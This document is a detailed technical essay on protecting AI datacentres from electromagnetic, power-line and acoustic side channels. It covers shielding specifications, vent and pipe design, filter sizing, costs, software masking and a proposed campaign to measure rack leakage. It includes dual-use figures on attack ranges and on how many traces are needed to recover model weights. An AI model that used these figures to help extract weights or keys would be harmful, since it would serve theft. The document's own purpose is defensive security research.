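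*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the think tank IAPS, gives side channels more prominence. It lists them first among neglected attack techniques, ahead of hardware tampering and the theft of weights over a network. It describes today's AI hardware as "likely poorly defended" and notes that independent researchers have trouble studying it because the designs are secret. Its recommendations include a security standard developed in stages and government funding to harden AI chips against side channels.

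IAPS bases its assessment on interviews and other input from 21 security experts. Expert input helps find gaps in current practice but can't establish how much a rack leaks. IAPS's example of a secret at risk is an encryption key, which fits the evidence better than a whole model would. It considers model weights unusually easy to defend because terabytes of data are hard to move out unnoticed.

### Whether to protect against emanations now

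The main argument for acting early is that adding a continuous metal shield to a working datacentre would be far more disruptive than changing software or networks, which a company can do in months. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to do so. It therefore gives priority to measures that need years of planning. IAPS also argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start.

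Eavesdroppers with an antenna don't touch the target's network and may leave no evidence, so the lack of known cases at datacentres is weak evidence about how likely such an attack is.

The argument for other priorities is that attackers usually have easier options. Jaikaran and Benson write that ordinary cyberattacks give direct access to data so successfully that attackers rarely need to collect it indirectly. Jacobs reports that Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told reporters that emanation attacks are real but very difficult. Quintin was talking about activists, who face less capable opponents than an AI company might. IAPS mentions a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023, which the company attributed to a lone attacker. Money spent on shielding would not protect against a stolen password, a bribed employee or a tampered chip.

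A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose shielding costs C if the owner installs it during construction and R if the owner adds it later, including the lost computing time. If p is the probability that the site will eventually need it, building it in costs less on average when:

C < p × R

If adding the shielding later would cost four times as much, installing it during construction is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is above 25%. Supporters of early action think adding it later would cost far more, while sceptics think it is unlikely to be needed. Neither side has published figures for an accelerator hall. The calculation also assumes that an owner who waits will add the shielding before anyone steals anything. Allowing for earlier theft strengthens the case for installing it during construction.

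The value of p depends on the site's other defenses. I think Jaikaran and Benson's argument is convincing for an ordinary AI datacentre, which is connected to the internet and has many staff and suppliers. It is much weaker for a facility that meets the rest of the SL5 standard. That facility would have no outside network connection, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the most sensitive area, and a rule that nobody enters alone. Side channels become more attractive to a determined state when it can't get in by the usual routes. The memo makes an exception for such cases, noting that a foreign intelligence service may sometimes prefer a passive method because it lowers the risk of detection.

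The owner doesn't have to protect everything equally. Encryption keys are the secret most exposed to a slow leak, and the equipment that stores and uses them takes up far less space than the GPUs, so shielding it first would cost a small part of what shielding a hall would. The SL5 standard is also selective, requiring shielded racks only for systems that process the most sensitive models. At a large inference or training site, however, those systems could include most of the accelerators.

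## What shielding an accelerator hall would take

A sealed metal room can weaken radio signals by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion. An accelerator hall can't stay sealed, because more than 100 kilowatts of electricity enters each rack and leaves it as heat. The openings for power, cooling, data and people therefore mostly determine how well the shield works, and they probably account for most of its cost.

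### Where to put the shield

An operator can shield a card, a rack or a room, or guard enough land to keep listeners at a distance.

| Protection | What it stops | Effect on maintenance and cooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metal cover on the card | Some radiation at its source | Competes with the cold plate for space, and the manufacturer has to design it |
| Shielded rack | Antennas in the same hall, including a neighbouring tenant's | Every repair opens the shield, and each rack needs its own filters and pipe fittings |
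| Shielded room | Antennas outside the room | Staff can open racks freely, but every cable, pipe and duct has to cross the shield |
| Guarded land | Distant antennas | None |

None of these stops someone who can open a rack and place a probe on the chip.

In *RF Shielding Solutions*, Kform advertises shielded cabinets the size of a standard rack. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from an AI research non-profit, proposes enclosing eight racks together in sheet metal, with metal sheets between them, as a compromise between shielding each rack and shielding the whole room. NVIDIA's standard building block is also eight racks. The calculations below use a block of GB300 racks, which draws about 1.1 megawatts.

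Much less than 100 dB of shielding would stop the published antenna attacks. By the far-field rule, 50 dB would cut ModelSpy's range from 6 metres to 2 centimetres. If the noise comes from the receiver, the RTX 4090 experiment would need 200 billion traces instead of 2 million, and recording them at 50 passes a second would take more than 120 years. The other 50 dB are a margin for better equipment, unpublished methods and wear.

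### What the specifications require

NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), usually called NSA 94-106, requires tests from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. Rooms built to it can weaken signals by 100 dB up to 10 GHz, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (a SCIF is a secure room for US intelligence material). *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), a construction contract template from the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), offered designers a choice of 50 dB or 100 dB shielding. A 2026 specification in WBDG, the government's online library of building standards, has since replaced that template.

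| Document | Magnetic fields | Electric fields and radio waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA 94-106 | Tests from 1 kHz to 1 MHz | 100 dB up to 10 GHz |
| Army Corps template | 20 dB at 14 kHz, rising to 50 or 100 dB at 200 kHz or 1 MHz | 50 or 100 dB from 14 kHz to 1 or 10 GHz |
| Public tender for a room of about 4 by 5 metres | 55 dB at 10 kHz, 90 dB at 200 kHz, 100 dB at 1 MHz | 100 dB from 15 kHz to 1 GHz, and at 10 GHz |
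| IEEE 299 | Test method from 9 kHz, no required level | Test method up to 18 GHz, no required level |
| ICD 705 | No figure | No figure |

The tender on BidNet Direct shows that ordinary buyers can order this level of shielding, at least for a small room. CISA's *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* (2019) recommends at least 80 dB of shielding up to 10 GHz for its highest level of protection against electromagnetic pulses.

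ICD 705, the set of rules for building SCIFs, recommends a wall with a layer of foil between two sheets of drywall. Its basic design has no shielding in the floor or ceiling. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, from *In Compliance Magazine*, compares measurements from a room with this wall and one built to NSA 94-106. The foil-walled room also had a shielded floor and ceiling, radio-tight doors, filters and treated pipes, yet it provided less shielding than the other room, by 55 dB or more on average and by as much as 80 dB. Its windows explain part of the gap, and its owner had asked for only 10 to 30 dB of shielding. The test frequencies also differed somewhat between the rooms.

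ICD 705 matters to AI companies because the SL5 standard bases its Red Zones on it. The relevant section, *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, does not specify a shielding level in decibels. A company could follow the recommended construction and still have a room that leaks signals a good antenna could pick up from outside.

### Acceptance tests and wear

To test a shield, a technician measures the signal between two antennas with nothing between them, then places them on opposite sides of the wall and measures again. The difference in decibels is the shielding effectiveness. NSA requires four test frequencies for magnetic fields, five for electric fields and four for radio waves. The contractor has to test around every door frame, duct, filter and accessible joint, and at least once for every 17 square metres of surface. The lowest result counts as the result for the whole enclosure. A hall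 30 metres long, 20 wide and 5 high has 1,700 square metres of surface, so it would need about 1,300 readings at 100 locations, plus those at the doors and openings.

USACE also requires a leak test along every seam. A technician sends a current at about 100 kHz through the shield, runs a small probe along the welds and marks any place where the reading jumps by more than 10 dB. Technicians test before concrete covers any of the steel, before the wall finishes go on, and when the building is ready for use. A faulty weld under a concrete floor is hard to reach, so the US Air Force opposes pouring concrete over floor shielding.

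Seams matter because a shield works by letting currents flow freely across its surface. A gap interrupts them and radiates like an antenna. A common engineering estimate for the shielding that remains at a gap of length L is:

shielding in dB = 20 × log₁₀(λ / 2L)

At the RTX 4090's core clock frequency, the wavelength is 11.7 cm. A 1 cm strip of paint between two panels would leave about 15 dB of shielding at that frequency, and a 1 mm gap would leave about 35 dB.

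Doors wear out fastest. Many seal with rows of springy metal fingers, which bend, break and collect dirt. USACE requires enough maintenance supplies for three years or 50,000 openings, whichever is greater. A hall door that opens 100 times a day reaches 50,000 in under a year and a half. If an entrance has two doors in a row, one can stay shut while the other is open. According to In Compliance Magazine, a single door can't currently meet both the acoustic rules for a SCIF and the 100 dB requirement, so builders install two doors or a vestibule.

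Welded shields also last longer than bolted ones. USACE recommends welded steel for a lasting 100 dB and associates bolted panels with 50 dB and a life of ten years or less. Bolts loosen and contact surfaces corrode, so a bolted room can lose tens of decibels within a few years. The standard US specification for demountable rooms, also in WBDG, covers only rooms smaller than 50 square metres, which might be enough for eight racks and their aisles but not for a hall.

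Later building work can damage the shielding as much as wear does. In a SCIF with foil walls, the screws that hold the outer drywall go through the foil. Contractors who hang pipes and ducts from the ceiling can add hundreds of holes. A datacentre replaces its hardware every few years, often with new pipes and cables, so the operator would need to control every hole and repeat the leak test after each refit. USACE requires permanent test wires under the floor and in other inaccessible places, so staff can repeat the test without tearing up the building.

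### Air vents

Air and water can cross a shield through metal tubes that are too narrow for radio waves. Every tube has a cutoff frequency, and waves below it die out along the tube instead of travelling through. For a round tube of diameter d, the cutoff is:

f_c = 0.586 × c / (n × d)

Here c is the speed of light and n is the factor by which the tube's contents slow radio waves, which is 1 for air. An air-filled tube of length L weakens a lower frequency f by about:

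32 × (L/d) × √(1 − (f/f_c)²) dB

USACE requires a cutoff frequency at least 1.5 times the highest frequency the shield has to stop and, for 100 dB of attenuation, a tube five times as long as it is wide. The formula gives 119 dB for such a tube at its highest permitted frequency, so the rule includes a small margin.

A honeycomb vent is a panel of many such tubes. To shield up to 10 GHz, its cells must be less than 12 mm wide and the panel about 6 cm deep. The vent's area depends on the air flow. Cooling a 130-kilowatt rack with air alone would take about 7 cubic metres of air a second if the air warmed by 15 °C. At 5 metres a second, the speed at which USACE specifies the pressure drop, that requires 1.4 square metres of open vent for the incoming air and the same for the outgoing air. A block of eight racks would need about 23 square metres in total.

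Liquid cooling makes a hall much easier to shield. In a GB300 rack, air removes only 18 kilowatts, so the flow falls to 1 cubic metre a second. If the operator puts the air coolers inside the shield, this heat also leaves in water, and the vents only have to supply fresh air for staff. A honeycomb that blocks radio waves still lets fan noise and coil whine through, because sound has no comparable cutoff in a narrow tube.

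### Water pipes

If water carries away all 130 kilowatts and warms by 10 °C, the rack needs about 3 litres a second, which a 50 mm pipe can carry at a moderate speed. This pipe has a cutoff of 3.5 GHz when empty. Water slows radio waves by a factor of almost 9, so filling the pipe lowers the cutoff to about 0.4 GHz. Water also absorbs radio waves, more strongly at higher frequencies, which partly offsets the lower cutoff. The table shows both effects for a pipe 25 cm long (five diameters), with pure water at 25 °C.

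| Frequency | Empty pipe | Pipe full of water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 GHz | 160 dB | 138 dB |
| 0.5 GHz | 158 dB | 4 dB |
| 1 GHz | 153 dB | 11 dB |
| 1.7 GHz | 140 dB | 29 dB |
| 2.565 GHz | 109 dB | 65 dB |
| 5 GHz | Almost none | Over 200 dB |

A pipe that is adequate for a 100 dB shield when empty lets nearly all of a 0.5 GHz signal through when full of water. It would have to be about 6 metres long to reach 100 dB at that frequency. Hot water absorbs less, so at the 45 °C that Rubin racks accept, attenuation at 2.565 GHz falls from 65 dB to about 39 dB. Many cooling loops contain glycol, which absorbs more. USACE allows pipes up to 100 mm wide in a shield that works up to 1 GHz, but that limit is suitable only for pipes filled with air, not water. An inspector who tests the room before the pipes are filled would miss the problem.

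Replacing the 50 mm pipe with a bundle of a hundred 5 mm tubes, each 10 cm long, solves this problem. By the same calculation, the bundle gives about 100 dB of attenuation at any frequency, even with water at 45 °C. It has the same open area as the pipe but clogs more easily. The main pipe for the whole block would also need a bundle, because carrying 26 litres a second at 2 metres a second requires a pipe about 13 cm wide.

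The pipe also has to make continuous contact with the shield, or it will carry currents out along its surface. Rubber hoses have to connect to metal pipe before they reach the wall. To guard against an operator who hides a transmitter in the cooling system, MIRI suggests letting the water fall through air into a tank inside the enclosure. The air gap interrupts electrical signals and ultrasound in the water.

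### Power filters

*Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* (Currie, 2023) describes protections against eavesdropping through power, telephone and control lines. Currie is a director of MPE, which makes filters for this purpose. A power filter lets the slowly alternating mains current through, while its coils resist rapid changes in current and its capacitors divert fast signals to the metal case.

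At 480 volts, a block of eight racks draws about 1,300 amperes in each of three phases. USACE treats filters above 1,000 amperes as non-standard and recommends running filters at half their rating if the load substantially distorts the mains current. At half rating, the block needs nine 1,000-ampere filters, three per phase, or twelve if the neutral wire also needs three. A 100-megawatt site needs about a thousand. Modern server power supplies draw fairly clean current, so half as many might be enough.

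The filters also add heat and leakage current:

- A filter may lower the voltage by up to 2%. If the cause were entirely electrical resistance, the filters for one block would give off 22 kilowatts. The true figure should be much lower, because a coil can lower the voltage without wasting energy. NSA limits the temperature rise of the filter's case to 25 °C above the room after ten hours at full load.
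- The capacitors draw mains current even when the racks are idle. USACE allows up to 30% of the rated current, or 300 amperes for a 1,000-ampere filter. In a balanced three-phase supply, these currents mostly cancel, but any imbalance flows to ground and can trip safety equipment.

NSA 94-106 requires 100 dB of filtering from 1 kHz up, whereas the Army Corps template starts at 14 kHz. Nearly all of the signal that identified training on an H200 was below 20 kHz, so a filter built to the template could miss much of it. The capacitors in the rack's power supplies may remove this signal before it reaches the filter, but nobody has measured this.

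The operator could reduce the current by bringing in power at a higher voltage and putting the transformer inside the shield. At 13,800 volts, the block would draw only 46 amperes per phase, though the filters would have to withstand that voltage. A more thorough method is to place a motor outside and a generator inside, joined by a nonconducting shaft, so that no power wire crosses the shield. If each machine were 95% efficient, the pair would waste more than 100 kilowatts per block, and the motor's load would still follow the racks' slow power swings.

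Electronic converters with batteries waste less energy. They can steady the incoming current if the batteries are large enough, but their switching creates electrical noise, so they still need filters.

### Data lines

Data is the easiest of the four to get through a shield, because optical fibre doesn't conduct electricity. Fibres can pass through a narrow metal tube that works like one cell of a honeycomb vent. Installers have to remove any metal strengthening wires first, because a conductor would turn the tube into a coaxial cable, which has no cutoff frequency.

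Most of the traffic between racks already uses fibre, but a hall's fire alarms, door controls, temperature sensors and management networks also have copper wires. Each of these needs a filter or a conversion to fibre. *In Compliance Magazine* describes facilities that filtered all their power lines but left data cables untreated because they came in through the floor. An untreated wire that crosses the shield, even through the floor, can pick up signals inside the room and radiate them outside.

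### What still gets through

A metal wall stops radio waves easily. At 800 MHz, they fade within about 7 micrometres of mild steel, so a sheet 1 mm thick is about 140 times thicker than necessary for a substantial effect, as MIRI calculates. Slow magnetic fields are much harder to stop. They weaken only if they change fast enough to drive strong currents in the metal. For a hollow metal sphere of radius r with a thin wall of thickness t, the fraction that gets through follows the formula for a capacitor or battery that smooths a power supply, with this time constant:

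τ = μ₀σrt / 3

σ is the metal's conductivity and μ₀ is a physical constant. A copper sphere 6 metres across with walls half a millimetre thick has a τ of 37 milliseconds. It lets through 97% of a field that oscillates once a second, but only 0.4% of one that oscillates a thousand times a second. Steel also diverts steady fields because it is magnetic, but a steel sphere of the same size with 3.4 mm walls would weaken them by only about 13%.

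Distance is the protection against low-frequency magnetic fields. Xiao and colleagues received magnetic signals from inside a Faraday cage at a maximum range of 35 cm, and shielding can stop the longer-range gigahertz version of their signal. MIRI lists 1.5 metres as the longest range for a magnetic signal through a cage, at 40 bits a second. USACE recommends leaving at least a metre between the shield and the building's outer wall so that technicians can test the shield. A 2-metre gap with controlled access would block most attempts to receive these magnetic signals.

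Neither the shield nor the distance hides the total power draw, because all of the energy must enter through the wall. A training rhythm that repeats every second produces sidebands only 1 Hz from the mains frequency. No practical filter at this scale could remove them while passing the mains current, so hiding the rhythm requires smoothing the load.

### Costs

A brief search found no government project or company that has published a price per square metre or per megawatt for a shielded accelerator hall. The closest figures are for protecting buildings against electromagnetic pulses, which also requires a metal enclosure, filters and treated openings.

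| Source | New building | Existing building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radasky (2015) | 3% to 4% extra | 10% to 20% extra |
| Piemonte (2020) | 5% to 10% extra | Over 30% extra |
| Caruso, first estimate | 5% to 8% extra | More than for a new building |
| Caruso, second estimate | About 10% extra | Not stated |

The first two estimates come from a document by BEST EMP Solutions, a company that sells this protection. Caruso's are in Interference Technology's *Data Centers Vulnerable EMPs Say Experts* and Data Center Knowledge's *Provide Cloud Services to the Feds Study the Space Weather Threat*. These are rough opinions, and pulse protection differs somewhat from TEMPEST shielding. For example, it needs surge arresters, and USACE specifies testing its filters from the outside in and TEMPEST filters from the inside out.

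Assuming a datacentre without its computers costs $10 million per megawatt, an extra 3% to 10% for shielding comes to $300,000 to $1 million per megawatt. MIRI estimates far less. It puts the parts to protect eight racks at $35,000 to $150,000, which is about $32,000 to $138,000 per megawatt, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. MIRI expects filters to be the largest item. The steel for the enclosure costs only a few hundred dollars before fabrication.

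Secrecy would probably cost more than MIRI's figure. The survey took three weeks, assumes mass production and leaves out guards and inspections. It is also about checking international agreements, where a leak of a few thousand bits a second is tolerable. That is too much for secrecy, because at 5,000 bits a second a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a twentieth of a second.

Radasky's cost ranges for pulse protection imply that retrofitting costs about 2.5 to 7 times as much as building the protection in, so building it early pays off if the chance of needing it is above roughly 15% to 40%. The threshold for an accelerator hall is probably lower, because a retrofit would also idle computers that cost around $32 million per block.

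### Changing the computation instead

Software can make the signal harder to interpret, so the weights are safer even from someone inside the shield. A brief search found no measurements of the overhead of any such method on a language model running on datacentre GPUs, so the figures in this table are rough calculations.

| Measure | Extra work | Increase in traces needed to find a weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
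| Shuffling 128 groups of products | Small | 128 to 16,000 times |
| Masking with two parts | At least twice the matrix arithmetic | About 60,000 times |
| Dummy work that doubles the noise | Up to twice the energy | 2 times |
| 20 dB of shielding, for comparison | None | 100 times, if the noise comes from the receiver |

Shuffling works because a sum is the same in any order, apart from small rounding differences. If a layer adds 2,048 products in groups of 16, the software can process the 128 groups in a new random order each time. A listener who examines one moment in the trace then finds the right group there only once in 128 runs, which cuts the correlation by a factor of 128 and multiplies the number of traces needed by 128². Adding up all 128 moments reduces that multiplier to 128. Reordering whole groups adds little overhead, but only the chip's designer could shuffle the products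 within a single Tensor Core instruction.

Masking splits each weight w into a random number r and the remainder w − r. The GPU multiplies both by the input x, and the sum is still correct:

rx + (w − r)x = wx

Neither part reveals the weight by itself, so the listener has to combine the leakage from both, which roughly squares the correlation. For the RTX 4090 experiment, this would reduce the correlation from 0.004 to 0.000016 and raise the number of traces needed from about 2 million to about 110 billion.

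Masking makes the GPU read and multiply twice as many numbers. Reading weights from memory usually limits how fast a language model generates text, so masking would probably at least halve its speed. The GPU also needs a steady supply of new random numbers, and the results have to stay split until the next layer, which is awkward for functions such as softmax. Masking works best with integers, because adding a large random number to a floating-point weight loses some of the weight's digits. It can also fail without warning if the chip stores the two parts in the same register one after the other, because which bits flip then depends on both parts.

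Dummy work is a poor defense for weights because it uses a lot of energy to make little noise. A radio jammer needs far less energy to add the same noise, and inside a metal enclosure it wouldn't disturb the neighbours' Wi-Fi. MIRI calculates that limiting a hidden transmitter with 1 GHz of bandwidth to 1,000 bits a second requires keeping its signal 62 dB below the noise. A designer can reach that ratio with any mixture of shielding and jamming. The defender knows the jamming signal and can subtract it to listen for hidden transmitters. Ordinary radios have done this with 39 dB of cancellation.

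Shuffling and masking do nothing to hide when a model is training, and little to hide its layers. They are most practical for protecting encryption keys, because operations on keys use so little of a datacentre's computing that making them ten times slower would hardly affect the service.

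## The measurements that would settle the question

Existing instruments can measure the leakage from an accelerator rack. Xiao and colleagues recorded consumer cards from metres away with a USRP B210, a small software-defined radio. Their 141,000 runs, at an average of 0.12 seconds per recording, add up to less than five hours of signal. Getting access to a working rack is harder, because a rack costs about $4 million and its owner may not want anyone to publish what it leaks.

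A campaign could proceed in six stages. The times are rough estimates.

| Stage | Instruments | Frequency range | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One datacentre card in a screened chamber | Near-field probes, antennas at 25 cm, 1 m and 3 m, wideband receiver | 10 kHz to 10 GHz | 3 months |
| One production rack with its covers and cooling | The same antennas at 1 to 10 m, current clamps on cables and pipes, a small test transmitter | 10 kHz to 10 GHz | 4 weeks |
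| The same rack among running neighbours | Several antennas that share a clock | The bands in which the rack leaked | 2 weeks |
| A working hall, at the wall and the site boundary | Directional antennas, magnetometers | 0.1 Hz to 6 GHz | 8 weeks |
| The power feed, from rack to substation | Current and voltage probes with GPS clocks | Up to 1 MHz at the card, 10 kHz in the building and 100 Hz at the substation | 2 weeks |
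| Sound and vibration | Microphones, vibration sensors on frames and pipes | 1 Hz to 100 kHz | A few days per location |

The first stage should give the analyst every advantage, and each later stage should remove some of them. If the analyst finds nothing under easy conditions, there is little reason to run the harder test. The power and sound measurements can run alongside the others.

### Four questions to score separately

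Each stage should test four questions, each with its own measure of success, because a single verdict of "leaks" or "doesn't leak" would not distinguish a leak that reveals that a cluster is training from one that reveals a model's weights.

- Can an analyst name the job? With ten jobs to choose from, guessing is right 10% of the time. It takes about 470 recordings to distinguish a true accuracy of 15% from guessing, with a 5% risk of error in either direction.
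- Can an analyst recover the layers of an unfamiliar network? Software that knows which layers usually follow others can produce a plausible network from pure noise. The score to beat is therefore the edit distance that the same software achieves on recordings with no signal.
- Does the signal differ between fixed and random data? This is the leakage test, which doesn't require the analyst to recover anything.
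- Can an analyst recover a value? The team should choose 100 weights at random in advance and publish the key rank of every one. By chance, about one of them would land in the top 1% of candidates, and four or more would do so only about 2% of the time.

Choosing the weights in advance would remove the main doubt about the three key ranks from the RTX 4090 experiment.

Some recordings in the first test should contain a job that isn't on the list, and "none of these" should be an allowed answer. Alhalawani and colleagues found that their 50-word classifier, which had no such option, confidently labelled medical words from outside its vocabulary as one of the 50. A classifier for datacentre jobs could make the same mistake with any program that wasn't in its training data.

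### Controls and detection limits

A failure to find leakage means little unless the same equipment would have detected any leakage present. The team needs a positive control, a known signal that the analysis should detect. For the radio tests, this could be a battery-powered transmitter beside the GPU sending a known pattern. The team lowers the transmitter's power in steps until the analysts start to miss the signal. This measures the detection limit directly, including the effects of any weaknesses in the antennas, software and analysis.

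Separate groups should run the jobs and analyse the recordings. The first group chooses the jobs with a random number generator and keeps the log. The second submits its answers and finished analysis code before anyone opens the log. The order of the runs must also be random. If all the fixed-data runs were in the morning and all the random-data runs in the afternoon, the room warming up could be enough to produce a positive result in the leakage test.

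The classifier should be tested on recordings from cards and sites that were not used to train it. Alhalawani and colleagues took their training and test traces from the same collection, so their result doesn't show whether their classifier would work on other machines. ModelSpy lost much of its accuracy on cards from an unfamiliar series, so a datacentre test without new cards could greatly overstate the risk.

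For the leakage test, the team can calculate a detection limit before it records anything. With n traces in each group and a threshold of T, the smallest difference that the test will find 95% of the time is:

smallest difference = (T + 1.64) × √(2/n)

With a million traces in each group and a threshold of 5.9, the smallest detectable difference between the groups is 0.011 standard deviations of the noise. If the receiver's noise is −100 dBm in an 8 MHz band, this corresponds to a signal of roughly −140 dBm, or 10⁻¹⁷ watts. This calculated limit should agree with the one measured using the transmitter. If the measured limit is much worse, the recordings are probably misaligned.

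### A threshold for long recordings

The usual threshold of 4.5 is too low for long recordings. Alhalawani and colleagues' traces have about 11.25 million samples each, and they count a leak as detected if the result exceeds 4.5 at any sample. Chance alone exceeds 4.5 in either direction with a probability of 6.8 in a million. If the samples are independent, a device that leaks nothing would therefore produce this many false alarms on average:

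11,250,000 × 0.0000068 ≈ 76

To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the team has to divide that 5% among all the samples. The false-alarm probability for each sample is then 4.4 in a billion, which corresponds to a threshold of about 5.9. Each additional antenna position adds samples and raises the threshold.

| Samples tested | False alarms expected at 4.5 | Threshold for a 5% overall error | Traces needed, compared with 4.5 |
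| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 4.6 | 1.03 times |
| 1 million | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 times |
| 11.25 million | 76 | 5.9 | 1.7 times |
| 11.25 million at each of 100 positions | 7,600 | 6.6 | 2.1 times |

For 11.25 million samples, the corrected threshold requires fewer than twice as many traces. Neighbouring samples in a real trace resemble each other, so false alarms come in clusters, but their average number stays the same. This clustering makes the corrected threshold slightly stricter than necessary.

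Repeating the test, the usual safeguard, also works and cuts the expected number of false alarms from 76 to about 0.0005. But the two runs have to be aligned to the exact sample, which is difficult on a GPU with an unsteady clock.

Alhalawani and colleagues' main finding doesn't depend on the threshold, because it is based on how often their classifier identified the right word. The correction matters most for a rack, where a faint result in the leakage test may be the only evidence.

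Statisticians have studied this problem for ordinary cryptographic chips. In *Towards Sound and Optimal Leakage Detection Procedure*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2017) adjust the decision for the length of the trace. They also describe higher criticism, which combines evidence from many samples and can find a leak spread thinly over a trace, so it would suit a long matrix multiplication. ISO/IEC 17825, the international standard for side-channel testing of cryptographic modules, uses the same kind of leakage test, but Whitnall and Oswald (2019) found serious statistical problems in its 2016 edition in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*. A laboratory could borrow procedures from the standard, but a pass wouldn't show that a GPU keeps a model's weights secret.

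### One card in a screened chamber

The first stage needs a datacentre card that fits an ordinary server, such as the H200 NVL. A screened chamber blocks signals from phones and radio stations, and absorbing foam on its walls stops reflections. The server is also in the chamber, so the team needs extra runs in which it sends the same commands but the GPU does almost nothing, because any signal that remains in those runs comes from the server.

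The team first has to find the frequencies at which the card radiates, which may differ from a consumer card's. Callan and colleagues' method of alternating between two activities would work, with the receiver stepping through the spectrum. Covering 10 GHz in steps of 8 MHz takes 1,250 steps. At one minute per step, that is 21 hours for each antenna position, or about a week for eight.

The tests of data leakage then use only the most promising frequencies. At 50 passes a second, collecting 2 million traces for the leakage test takes 11 hours, and collecting 20 million for value recovery takes less than five days. With 20 million traces, correlation analysis should rank the correct weight first if its correlation exceeds about 0.0017, well below the 0.004 estimated for the RTX 4090. The analysts should get all the help that Horvath and colleagues had, including known inputs and seven of the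 eight weights in each stored result.

An RTX 4090 in the same chamber makes a good positive control. If the equipment detects its leakage but not the datacentre card's, the cards differ. If it detects neither, something is probably wrong with the experiment.

If the leakage test found nothing at 25 cm after 20 million traces, while the control worked, researchers could stop trying to recover weights with an antenna. One further leakage test on a rack would still be worthwhile, since its GPUs sit on a different board. Failure to identify the running job from 1 metre would be more surprising, and would leave the power feed and the rack's own cables as the main suspected sources of leakage.

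### One rack, alone and among neighbours

A rack adds metal covers, 71 more GPUs and many cables. The technicians first compare the same jobs with the covers on and off. They then replace one tray with the test transmitter to measure how much the ordinary covers weaken a signal at each frequency. Clamps on the power cables, network cables and coolant pipes show whether any of them carry the signal out of the rack.

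The most valuable measurement may take less than a minute. The estimates for finding a weight in a rack depend mainly on r, the noise that each neighbouring GPU adds as a fraction of the noise in a single-card recording. To measure r, the team runs the same job on one GPU, first with the other 71 idle and then with all of them busy. The noise power should rise by a factor of 1 + 71r. For example, an 8.1-fold rise would mean that r is 0.1. A thousand traces are enough to measure the noise power to within about 5%, and they take 20 seconds to record at 50 passes a second. Even without the rest of the campaign, the result would narrow the estimated recording time for the 1-metre attack, which now ranges from days to years.

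The rack would also show how much shielding is necessary. For each kind of leakage:

shielding needed = signal outside the rack − weakest signal a listener can use + safety margin

Suppose that the signal that shows which job is running reaches −95 dBm at 1 metre, that a listener can use anything above −140 dBm, and that the owner wants a 20 dB margin. The rack then needs 65 dB of shielding rather than 100 dB. These levels are invented, but the calculation bears directly on whether racks need full or reduced shielding, which the SL5 Task Force has not settled. Its list of *Open Questions* also includes whether the most sensitive systems need separation by rack, room or building. Thiergart and colleagues write that new evidence may change the standard's requirements.

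A full rack also gives a better idea of how much individual GPUs vary. If none of its 72 GPUs leaks more than a given amount, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of similar GPUs do. This assumes the 72 are a random sample, but a rack's GPUs may well come from one production batch.

The antenna work could end at this stage if analysts couldn't distinguish a busy rack from an idle one at 1 metre, the clamps found no signal on any cable or pipe, and the control worked. Otherwise, the team puts the rack back among its neighbours and compares three conditions: neighbours idle, neighbours working on the same training job, and neighbours running unrelated jobs. According to calculations, a shared job should make training easier to recognise but layers harder to recover. If layer recovery is no better than it would be from pure noise when a single neighbouring rack is running,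 the team doesn't need to test layer recovery from outside the hall.

### At the wall and the site boundary

Analysts outside the hall must deal with other people's radio signals and with changes that happen to follow the working day. To deal with both, the operator randomizes the schedule, dividing the test into 100 slots and tossing a coin for each to decide whether a block of eight racks trains a model or stays idle. The analysts guess what the racks were doing in each slot. They would get 65 or more right by luck in only about one in 570 such tests.

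With 20-minute slots, the test takes 33 hours at each location and leaves the block idle for about half that time. If the block cost $32 million and lasts four years, the idle time is worth about $15,000. Switching between training and inference instead would waste less computing time and test for information a competitor might want.

Antennas would cover the radio frequencies, and magnetometers would cover the slowly changing magnetic fields that pass through sheet metal. The test transmitter would stay inside the hall so the analysts could check that a signal of known strength reaches them. Unlike an acceptance test of a shielded room, which measures only how well the wall works, this test measures the computers' emissions that get through it. If the analysts do no better than guessing with measurements taken at the wall, but can still find the transmitter, the radio measurements don't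 need to continue to the site boundary.

### From the rack to the substation

For the power feed, the team measures the same job simultaneously at the card's cable, the rack's supply, the hall's distribution panel, the site's transformer and the substation. GPS clocks keep the recordings aligned. A test program makes the load rise and fall at a chosen frequency, from 0.1 Hz to 10 kHz, and the team divides the size of the swing at each meter by its size at the previous one. This shows how much of the swing each stage of the power system removes. Current estimates of this come mostly from calculation.

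Long recordings make small power swings detectable. A swing that repeats once a second gives 3,600 cycles in an hour, and averaging them cuts random noise by a factor of 60. One rack is enough for the test, and because it draws only around 0.1% of a 100-megawatt site's load, it is unlikely to disturb the grid. Swinging the whole cluster's load in sync could excite the grid's natural oscillations, so that test would need the utility's consent.

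Once a frequency falls below the detection limit at one meter, the team can ignore it at every meter further out. The training rhythm is the most likely to remain detectable at the substation. An operator with load-smoothing software could run Kimpson and colleagues' detector at the grid connection for a month, turning the smoothing off for some randomly chosen hours. If the detector finds training when the smoothing is off but does no better than its false-alarm rate when it is on, the smoothing works against that detector. The operator's usual power logs are too slow, so someone has to install a faster meter.

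Part of this work doesn't need GPUs. RISE, a Swedish research institute, has a project that uses server emulators to test power and cooling equipment for racks of up to 1 megawatt. If the emulators can change their load quickly enough, they could replay the power draw of a training run through real power supplies and batteries. They couldn't replace GPUs in the radio tests, because the radio signals come from the chips and boards.

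### Microphones and vibration sensors

The first sound test should take place in the chamber, with a microphone 10 cm from the card to pick up coil whine. Fans outside the chamber should supply the cooling air through a pipe. The sensors should include an ultrasound microphone with a true sampling rate high enough to confirm any tones it detects.

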